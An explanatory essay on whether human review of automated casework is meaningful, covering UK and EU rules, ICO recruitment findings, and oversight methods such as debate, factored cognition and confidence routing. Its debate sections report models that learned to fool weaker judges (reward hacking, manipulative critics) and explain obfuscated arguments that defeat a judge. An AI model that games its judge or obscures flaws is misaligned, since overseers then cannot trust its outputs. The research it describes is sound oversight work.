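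Suppose the housing software collects the records, compares the figures and recommends a refusal, which an official then signs. If the official relies heavily on the recommendation, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the recommendation may already be the decision. It would then be solely automated, because no person took part in producing it, and the official's signature wouldn't by itself make the process lawful.

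The ruling doesn't perfectly fit a single office. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a housing office that runs its own software can be held to account for the whole process, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. But the usual test gives much the same result, because an official who simply adopts the recommendation is not meaningfully involved. UK courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

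It is also hard to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. An official who follows 980 of 1,000 recommendations may be deferring to the software, or may have studied every file and found the software usually right. A record of which documents the official opened, and why they agreed, would be better evidence than the rate of agreement.

In SCHUFA, one number largely determined the outcome. The ruling applies most easily to a score or recommendation that drives the outcome alone, and it is less clear how it would treat a cross-part error, in which two figures drive the outcome together. Suppose the housing software makes no recommendation and only supplies an income of 33,000 and a limit of 27,000. The income doesn't require a refusal, since a household of three may earn up to 35,000, and neither does the limit. An official who compares the two will refuse the claim and may sincerely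 believe that they made the decision themselves, although the software's choices left only one possible answer.

### What a reviewer must know about the parts they did not handle

None of these standards specifies what a person needs to know about the parts of a case that a machine or a colleague has settled. The requirements to consider all relevant data or factors come closest. In an interdependent case, the household size is relevant to judging the income, so a strict reading would require the official to consider both. But the official can recognise that the household size is relevant only if they already know the two are linked. An office could instead tell its officials to read everything, as the Home Office tells asylum caseworkers who use AI summaries.

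The ICO's wording leaves room for a reviewer to miss relevant facts, as one of its own examples shows. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a manager reviews the system's data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, although the example doesn't require the manager to check when the employee was due to start. If the employee had agreed a later start time with a supervisor, and the agreement was in another file, the manager would have reviewed accurate data and the warning would still be wrong.

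The criterion on data and factors is also unclear about how deep a review must go. An official who considers only the figures 33,000 and 27,000 has considered the factors behind the refusal, but can't see that they cover different households. To see that, the official has to open the underlying data, which are the tax records and the application form. The ICO asks for both data and factors, which favours opening the records, but a busy office could easily conclude that a summary sheet is enough.

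Some interdependent decisions might fall outside the UK rules. The ICO says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and uses software to reject the rest. A housing office could argue that comparing an income with a limit is also just applying a rule. The family could answer that the software also had to work out whose income to count and how many people live in the house, which goes beyond applying a rule. The family has the better argument, but the dispute shows that an error in a simple calculation can decide a case.

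In October 2026 the ICO addressed more directly how steps relate to one another, in a call for evidence on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says that organisations must judge the whole workflow, since several machine decisions can together have a significant effect on someone, and that a person who steps in at one stage may not be meaningfully involved. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) adds that the ICO is concerned about inaccurate information passing from one step to the next and affecting later decisions.

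This supports the objection to partial review, because an official who confirms one requirement provides input at one point in a chain. But the ICO is telling organisations how to classify a process, not telling the official which earlier steps to examine. The ICO recommends that the reviewer weigh the different factors the system relied on, but does not say whether they must also check that those factors fit together.

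The ICO considered giving more detailed advice and decided against it. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, compares four options. The most ambitious would have described the stages of automation and specified which of them amount to meaningful human involvement. It would also have reviewed technical and organisational measures that could help with compliance. The ICO rated this option green on four of five criteria, as many as the option it chose, but red on whether organisations and the regulator could deliver it. Its reasons for the red rating mostly concern the review and the possible new technical standards. It gave no separate argument against explaining which stages count as meaningful human involvement.

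Enforcement hasn't settled how much of a case a reviewer must study. National Law Review describes a large fine on a company whose online platform automatically deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The fine followed complaints from 171 people, and the company can still appeal. No person had assessed the deactivations, so the authority didn't have to decide how much review is enough. That question would arise if someone had looked at the customer ratings in each case but not at the evidence of fraud.

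### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO has examined how employers apply meaningful involvement when they hire. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most employers thought their software only supported decisions by hiring managers, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

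Typically the software scored candidates on their written applications and tests, and managers used a dashboard to choose who would go forward. Managers had many applications to get through, so they gave priority to candidates with high scores. The ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to review the scores or answers of people lower down. As a result, a manager could weigh up the successful candidate's answers but reject others in the same hiring round because of their scores, without reading their answers.

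In one case study, the software labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a full copy of the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated.

The manager in this example could see the answers, had the authority to choose and had been trained, but this wasn't enough because the manager didn't study the cases. The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult their CVs, and then decides. So the regulators' position requires someone to review the whole case for every person, including those the machine has ranked last.

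Selective reading also affects which mistakes people find. A manager who reads a green candidate's answers may find that the score was too high, but nobody is likely to find that a red candidate's score was too low. The rejected candidate may never learn the score. Over time, a manager could become more confident in the software because they never see its worst mistakes.

These findings come from 30 employers in one field. They show how managers used the scores, not whether the managers hired the right people. They are good evidence that organisations often fall short of the standard while believing they meet it, but they do not show how well people catch errors when they do study the whole case.

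Organisations describe their own oversight more favourably. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The assessment estimates that 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, make solely automated decisions. The ICO infers that the overall share is low because many systems keep a person involved. But many of the recruitment employers who believed a person was involved were apparently mistaken, so the true share could be considerably higher. In a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals, cited in the ICO's recruitment report, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

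### The ICO's answer on cost

Requiring someone to study every case will take up staff time, and employers can fairly ask whether the software is still worth buying. The ICO expects the extra cost of its guidance to be modest. It estimates £111 per organisation for reading and understanding the text, and it attributes most of the other costs, such as new procedures and record-keeping, to the legislation. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of publishing guidance, but it doesn't show whether the software is still worth buying, because the list of costs omits the hours that reviewers would spend on cases before each decision.

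The ICO also treats savings more generously than costs. Its table of benefits includes £4.7 million a year that businesses could save on legal advice, although the ICO says in a footnote that those savings come from the legislation, not the guidance.

A stronger reply is that organisations don't have to review every decision. In its recruitment report, the ICO tells employers they can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or let software decide and apply the safeguards. A housing office that can't afford to study every file could automate openly, explain its decisions and give a full review to anyone who asks. That would cost less, and it might be more honest than signing files that nobody has read. But the family with the adult son would then have to find the error themselves and wait up to a month for someone to act, or up to three months if the office considers the request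 complex.

The law does not always allow an organisation to let software decide alone. In the UK, an organisation that relies on sensitive information, such as information about health or religion, can do so only under stricter conditions. It needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition combined with a contract or legal authority. Many asylum claims and treatment plans involve such information. EU law is stricter still. The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

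The ICO acknowledges that employers use these tools to reduce human labour, which conflicts with the standard because it tends to reduce human involvement as well. An employer that bought software to avoid reading 500 applications would have to read all 500 to meet the standard, and the ICO has not estimated how much of the saving would be left.

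## The view that cases can be restructured so that parts can be checked

An office that can't have someone study every file could change how it sets out each case. If every part came with a statement of what it takes from the others, a person might be able to check one part properly without reading the rest. Software engineers have long worked this way, and AI safety researchers have tried related methods on questions that are too long or too hard for one person to judge.

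### Writing down what each part assumes

Checking every state a program can reach soon becomes impractical, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes a common way to avoid this, in which engineers check each component separately and combine the results. But a component may work only if the components around it behave in certain ways. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer writes down these conditions and checks the component on the assumption that they hold.

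Suppose an engineer wants to show that two components, M₁ and M₂, together have some property P. The engineer chooses an assumption A, shows that M₁ ensures P whenever A is true, and then shows that M₂ always makes A true. The two components together therefore have P, although nobody has examined them together. The argument fails if nobody checks that M₂ makes A true.

The system that refused the housing subsidy made two assumptions about the household and stated neither. The office could require it to print them:

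| Part | Figure | Assumed household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 33,000 | the couple and their son |
| Limit | 27,000 | the couple |

Each figure still looks right on its own, but anyone who checks the last column can now see the error, and a simple program that compares the two lists can detect it.

The office could go further and record the list of household members once, as a fact H that both calculations must use. Both sides of the comparison then cover the same people. Since the family qualifies with or without the son, it gets its subsidy whichever list the official records.

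If the shared fact is wrong, everything that uses it may be wrong too. If the son had earned 12,000 instead of 9,000, the family would be over the limit with him (36,000 against 35,000) and under it without him, so its subsidy would depend entirely on H. But this error lies in a single requirement, so an official who studies only the evidence about the household can find it. A partial review is therefore much more likely to catch this error than a mismatch between two requirements, and an office that always has a person decide who is in the household would be more likely still to catch it.

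The record also needs enough detail. If H were just the number three, the system could add up the wages of the couple and their son but set the limit for the couple and a new baby, and the numbers would match because both households have three people. A list of names would expose the mismatch. But an assumption that repeated the whole file would not reduce the amount of reading. Engineers face the same tension, and *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) identifies the main challenge as automatically finding a small assumption that still makes the argument work.

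Some requirements depend on each other. Suppose the son counts as a member of the household only if he is dependent on his parents, and that this is decided partly by the household's income. That income in turn depends on whether he is a member, so an official can't settle either question first. Engineers have rules for circular cases, but the rules need extra conditions to stop two unfounded assumptions from supporting each other. In casework it would probably be simpler to give both questions to one person.

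An assumption has to be written down before anyone can check it. Engineers traditionally wrote assumptions by hand, which limited the method's practical use, but some tools now propose an assumption, check the components and use the results to refine it. Researchers were still working on the method in 2025, for example in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. A housing office could borrow the idea of automatic search by changing one fact at a time in old files, such as the date when the son moved out, and recording which of the system's answers change. This would reveal the links that the software follows, but not links in the law that it ignores.

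### Splitting a question among people who don't see the whole

Assume-guarantee reasoning needs components whose behaviour engineers can state exactly. Factored cognition applies a looser version of the idea to questions in ordinary language. Ought, the research organisation that ran the factored cognition project, aimed to find out whether people can answer hard questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces for individuals "who don't know the big picture" (*Progress update*, 2018). In the same year, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues made a related proposal, in which a person splits up a hard task, models do the pieces, and the combined result helps to train a better model.

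An office could split the housing claim into four questions. Who belongs to the household? What do those people earn together? What is the limit for those people? Is the income within the limit? Different people could answer them, and nobody would need the whole file. But the questions about income and the limit have to include the list of members. If the office sends out all four questions at once, two people may guess differently about the son and repeat the original error.

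Ought built software for splitting questions in this way. One prototype, Mosaic, supported pointers, which let someone refer to a piece of information without copying or opening it. With a pointer, the questions about income and the limit could both refer to the same list of household members. Ought also ran experiments in which people evaluated structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a January 2020 report on these experiments, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

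The experiments did not settle how widely the approach applies. The following year, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, still called it an open question how far natural tasks can be split up. They tested the approach by summarising whole novels. They cut each book into passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise each passage. The model then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

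People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They needed to read only a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, not the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read whole books.

A later chapter may mention "the accident" without saying what happened, so someone who sees only that chapter can't summarise it properly. Wu and colleagues therefore also gave the model as many of its summaries of earlier passages as would fit. They tried including the earlier text itself, but the results were worse because the model could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

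This remedy gives the model context from before a passage but not from after it, so the model may omit a detail that turns out to matter three chapters later. Similarly, an official who summarises the son's wage slips before anyone has asked where he lives might reasonably leave out the address printed on them.

The finished summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. They often omitted important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, from a version of the model trained only to imitate human examples, introduces a woman named Laura with breast cancer and never explains what she has to do with the rest of the book. GPT-3 was weak by current standards, and models can now read a whole novel at once, so the 5% figure is out of date. But the problem with later information would also affect a stronger model or a person working through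 a file one piece at a time.

### Letting two models argue over the file

Written assumptions and split questions rely on someone knowing which parts depend on one another. In debate, an opponent has the job of finding those links. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who couldn't judge the question alone decides who wins. Each system gains by exposing mistakes in the other's argument, so a dispute about a large question can narrow to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

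*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute moves to a library that the function uses, then to the library's documentation, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

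In the housing office, a second model could object that the refusal counts three people's income but applies the limit for two, and quote the tax records and the application form. The official would only have to check two short quotations. Nobody would need to have listed the link between the income count and the limit beforehand, because the second model has the whole file.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, and was the first study to show that debate helps judges on a realistic task. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In the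 baseline, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar stories but had models do the arguing. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument and a second model picked the most persuasive. The researchers also measured how well judges did without help. The table shows how often judges in the two studies chose the right answer.

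| Study | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to judge a case without reading all of it. In the human debates, judges saw an average of only 3.5% of the story but were right 84% of the time. That is not far below the 92.5% or so that Michael and colleagues considered achievable, given that some questions were faulty or ambiguous. A single quotation would rarely have settled a question, because the questions required more than a sentence or two of context.

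Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts in which the human judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges answered 94% of those correctly. An office using debate could likewise accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone who reads the whole file.

Debate works only if a debater notices the important evidence. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use something important from the story. If neither model notices that the income and the limit cover different people, the official won't hear about it. Debate also needs evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Tax records and application forms can supply such quotations, but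 an applicant's credibility at an interview is much harder to show with a quotation.

The proposal assumes that a true position is easier to defend than a false one. Khan and colleagues found some support for this, since judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single consultant became more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models arguing one side of a question were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer, and that false claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. A judge who hasn't read the file will often be unsure, so much depends on how good the opposing debater is.

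### What training for debate has achieved since

Researchers have since used debate mainly to train models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges were more accurate when models had been trained to win debates against copies of themselves, and work in 2026 extended this to stronger models and to subjects such as mathematics and code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is already capable enough. They tested model judges, but an official who doesn't know the housing rules might have similar trouble telling a good objection from a bad one.

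In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge marked solutions without help, the trained model learned to fool it, so its marks rose while its real accuracy fell. Adding a critic that attacked each solution largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain also lasted, which matters when there is no answer key to show when training should stop.

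The critic also caused problems. Without a word limit, it learned to overwhelm the judge with long attacks and won almost every time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, reports that even with a limit of up to 150 words, the critic wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic flaw. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment in which a critic learned to call a solution correct and then denounce it in its final turn. The solutions improved during training, but the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

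More rounds of argument may help. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training, instead of training the models, by having them write several versions of each answer and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Longer debates made the judge harder to fool. Selecting the critic's arguments this way made no clear difference, so most of the benefit came from having a fixed critic.

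A critic that attacks everything is tolerable in training, because developers afterwards keep only the model that proposes answers. It would be much less acceptable when an official is deciding real claims, because an official who gave in to every forceful objection would overturn correct decisions along with wrong ones. These results are therefore better evidence that debate can produce more accurate systems than that it can help a person check a particular decision.

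### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Christiano was among the first to find a serious weakness in debate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that had to be wrong somewhere, though neither debater could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

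One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a suitable number X and say that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range in the same way.

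The same trick works without large numbers. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting each claim in a similar way gives four claims, of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

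The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may look much the same. Barnes and Christiano found that honest explanations of their physics problems soon ran to dozens of steps, and that a mistake in any one of many steps could undermine the conclusion. An expert may know the answer from experience but be unable to give a short argument that a layperson can verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, which may reach an answer in a few steps even when an argument that a person could check is far too long to write out.

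Casework could produce such arguments without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a system recommends refusing an asylum claim based on 40 small inferences, all of which must be right for the argument to hold. If each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is about 45% (0.98⁴⁰), so the argument is more likely to fail than to hold. Yet an official who checks any one inference has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong.

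Anyone with both figures and the names behind them can find the mistake in the housing refusal, so it is not an obfuscated argument. It resembles two easier problems that Barnes and Christiano encountered and largely solved. In one, each of a debater's claims is correct but together they are misleading. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to each round about which answer the claims support when taken together. Someone who had to answer that question about 33,000 and 27,000 would have a reason to ask whom each figure covers.

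The other problem arises when the answers to two questions depend on each other. Suppose an official thinks it 50% likely that the son belongs to the household. The income of 33,000 is right only if he does, and the limit of 27,000 is right only if he doesn't, so each figure has a 50% chance of being right. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both are right, but the true chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano solve this by asking for the second probability on the assumption that the first answer is true. If the income is right, the limit has a 0% chance of being right, which makes the mismatch obvious.

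### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which an obfuscated argument shouldn't win. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. If the estimator's later answers show that the prover was right, the prover earns points in proportion to the size of the error. In the last round, a person judges the claim instead of the estimator.

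Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can assign each claim a 90% probability of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate, even though the estimator can't locate it either.

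Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can compete with the prover in this way using a comparable amount of computation. An early version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which they corrected by redefining one of the conditions.

That condition is stability, which limits how far small doubts about the parts can add up. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4.

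Eligibility rules can be much less stable. If a claim succeeds only when it meets all 12 requirements, and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly marked as met, the conclusion could be wrong up to 12% of the time, so ρ = 12. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is about 64 when ρ is 4 and about 1,728 when ρ is 12. An opponent who picked at random from 12 claims in each round would do about as well.

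Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small for legal arguments, among other settings, because such arguments combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is plausible when a tribunal weighs the accounts of ten witnesses, but less so when an applicant loses a benefit by failing any single requirement.

When the prover can offer only unstable arguments, the method rejects them, even if they are correct. This is cautious when the alternative is to trust a misleading AI system. In a housing office, though, rejecting a correct argument could mean refusing a family that qualifies, so a person would have to take over the case.

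For correct answers to win, the prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that its argument raises. The estimator must give probabilities for combinations of answers, so that it could represent the fact that the son is either in the household for both figures or out for both. Twelve yes-or-no requirements have 4,096 combinations, so each round can include only a few claims. The guarantee is also only that training should reward correct answers on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular family.

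Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models this way on questions about long stories, and the models failed to learn. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou used small models and don't regard the result as a refutation. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the method's main advantage remains unproven in practice. The prover's difficulty matters for casework because correct answers to badly chosen questions can still lead to the wrong decision.

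### From stories and mathematics to case files

None of these experiments used case files or officials, and several differences make their results hard to apply to officials' decisions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which all annotators with enough time had agreed. Officials, however, may reasonably disagree about whether an adult son who is home for part of the year belongs to the household, and a debate can't reveal a right answer if the rules don't determine one.

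The debaters in the story experiments also had the complete text. A housing system that can't read attachments would give both its models the same incomplete file, so neither model's argument could include a lease sent as an attachment.

The accuracy figures come from tests in which each answer had an equal chance of being right. In a working office, most decisions are already right. Suppose an official follows a debate about each of 1,000 decisions, 100 of which are wrong, and judges right and wrong decisions with the same 88% accuracy. The official would correct 88 of the wrong decisions but overturn 108 of the 900 right ones, leaving 120 wrong instead of 100. Real officials might do better, since they would know that most decisions are right, but nobody has measured this.

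None of the experiments specifically tested how well people find cross-part errors. A judge can be right about 88% of stories and still get most of the questions that depend on a mismatch between two passages wrong, if such questions are rare.

Someone also has to decide where to divide a case. Wu and colleagues could leave this to a simple program because any passage of a novel can be summarized. A program that cut a housing file into equal lengths might separate the son's wages from the evidence of where he lives. To divide the file well, someone has to study whole cases and the rules behind them. An office with thousands of similar claims could do that work once for all of them, but an office where the parts of each case depend on one another in different ways would have to repeat it for every file.

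## The view that people should take whole cases or oversee the system

An office can avoid deciding where to divide a case by keeping it whole. It can use case routing, which sends each whole case to either a person or the software, or system-level oversight, in which software may decide nearly everything while people approve, test and audit the process. An office can do both, and one that routes cases needs some way to check how well the software handles the cases no person sees.

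### Setting the threshold

Case routing usually relies on a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the software's answer is to be right. If the office sets a threshold of, say, 80%, the software decides every claim that scores at least that much, and an official gets the complete file for each of the others. A higher threshold gives officials more work but should reduce the proportion of the software's decisions that are wrong.

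That doesn't always happen. Suppose the software produces these results on 1,000 old claims whose right answers are known:

| Confidence score | Claims | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| Below 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

With the threshold at 80%, the software decides 800 claims and gets 761 right, or 95.1%. Raising the threshold to 95% sends another 300 claims to officials, and the software's accuracy on the rest falls to 94%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. The middle band, from 80% to 95%, breaks that condition. Doku recommends testing for such reversals on past cases before relying on a threshold.

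The right threshold also depends on how good the officials are and what their time costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 and an official's time costs 10 per claim. If an official would lower the chance of a wrong decision by two percentage points, sending the claim to a person saves 20 on average, more than the official's time costs. If the official would lower it by only half a point, the average saving is 5, so the software should decide the claim.

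### Confidence when part of the case is missing

The housing software might register no uncertainty about the claim it wrongly refused, because each figure was correct for what it covered. Cases with hidden mismatches like this one could collect in the top band and produce the reversal in the table.

Calibrating the score doesn't solve this. If a score is calibrated, the software is right on, for example, 95% of the claims that it scores at 95%. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, 40 of them from families with a working adult son. The software gets all 40 wrong and makes 10 mistakes among the other 960. It is still right on 950 claims, so the score is calibrated even though the software is wrong about every one of those 40 families.

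Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data, as with a new customer with no history, from uncertainty caused by missing context, as when tastes change over time. Simple confidence scores handled missing data well. But in a test on film ratings from different periods, a score based on the number of past ratings produced three reversals, as many as choosing cases at random. Better signals, such as disagreement among several models, reduced this to one or two. Training software to recognise exceptional cases was also disappointing. Its performance fell from 0.71 to about 0.62 on new data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

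*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gives an example from law in which two sources had to be read together. Meta's AI assistant gave a settled answer on whether a 2018 amendment applied retrospectively, but missed that an earlier ruling on the point had since been recalled. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. A routing system that relied on this rating would not have sent the case to a lawyer at any threshold.

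Better training can help. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) note in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that language models tend to answer even when they lack the evidence. The researchers trained models to match their confidence to how often they answered correctly with each set of evidence. In tests on clinical diagnosis and on questions that require combining several facts, this cut a standard measure of error in the models' confidence by up to 60%. The trained models responded to which evidence was present, as well as how much. A housing system trained this way might learn to be less confident when a file has no lease, but it would probably need past cases in which a missing lease had led to answers that someone had recognised as wrong.

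Routing also gives one decision-maker all the requirements of a case without ensuring that they have all the facts. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a person and a machine each have information the other lacks, and the person chooses which cases to hand over. To illustrate their model, suppose the software can detect whether an income figure includes the son's wages, and the official knows only whether he lives at home. The figure is usable if it includes his wages and he lives at home, or if it excludes them and he lives elsewhere. All four combinations of these facts are equally common.

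The official and the software are each right half the time when working alone. But if the official hands over only the cases in which the son lives at home, a designer who knows this can program the software to accept the figure whenever it includes his wages, and the software will be right in every case it gets. The official still has to guess in the other half, so together they are right 75% of the time. Someone with both facts would be right every time.

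Routing can therefore do better than either party alone, but in this example it still does much worse than letting one person see everything. Greenwood and colleagues also prove that designing the best machine for such a handover is computationally hard in general. They found efficient methods for some simpler situations, including those where the right action splits into a part that depends on what the person sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees. Interdependent cases often don't split this way, so an office that wants people to take whole cases should first make sure they can open every record the software uses.

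### Evidence for allocating cases instead of sharing them

The case for routing rests largely on evidence that people often use a machine's advice poorly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI system's estimate of how likely each condition was, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. Some radiologists assessed different patients under each arrangement, while others assessed the same patients with and without the AI estimates. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

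The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the system's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their assessments improved when the system was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the system did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information to add but couldn't combine it well with the system's estimates.

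Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow worries a radiologist and also raises the AI estimate, treating these as two separate warnings counts the shadow twice.

They then calculated the best allocation, given how the radiologists actually behaved. When a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the software should decide almost everything. When a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases for the condition they focused on, mostly without seeing the AI estimate. Compared with unaided radiologists reading every X-ray, the most accurate mix reduced the cost of errors and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs.

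These results support giving a decision to either a person or a machine, but they support routing whole cases less strongly. The calculation treats one condition at a time and ignores interactions between conditions. Software could therefore assess a patient's heart while a radiologist assesses the same patient's lungs, which divides the work by requirement rather than by case. Agarwal and colleagues say that their approach best suits patients whose doctor already knows which condition matters. The AI system dates from 2019, and they leave open whether the findings extend to generative AI.

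Radiologists may also get better at using AI with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality. The results favor sharing cases with software, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy, and radiologists who agree with the software more often may just be deferring to it.

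*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a direct test of routing in fact-checking. About 1,500 people judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always followed the AI. But how much people contributed varied widely with the AI's estimate. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

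The researchers therefore recommended letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest. In a second experiment, this worked about as well as they had predicted. Showing people the AI's estimates for the cases they received barely helped. When the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent a substantial share of statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Dividing cases this way may therefore help less as models improve, at least for public facts that a model can learn or look up. A housing official who can telephone the family can get information that even a better model might not have.

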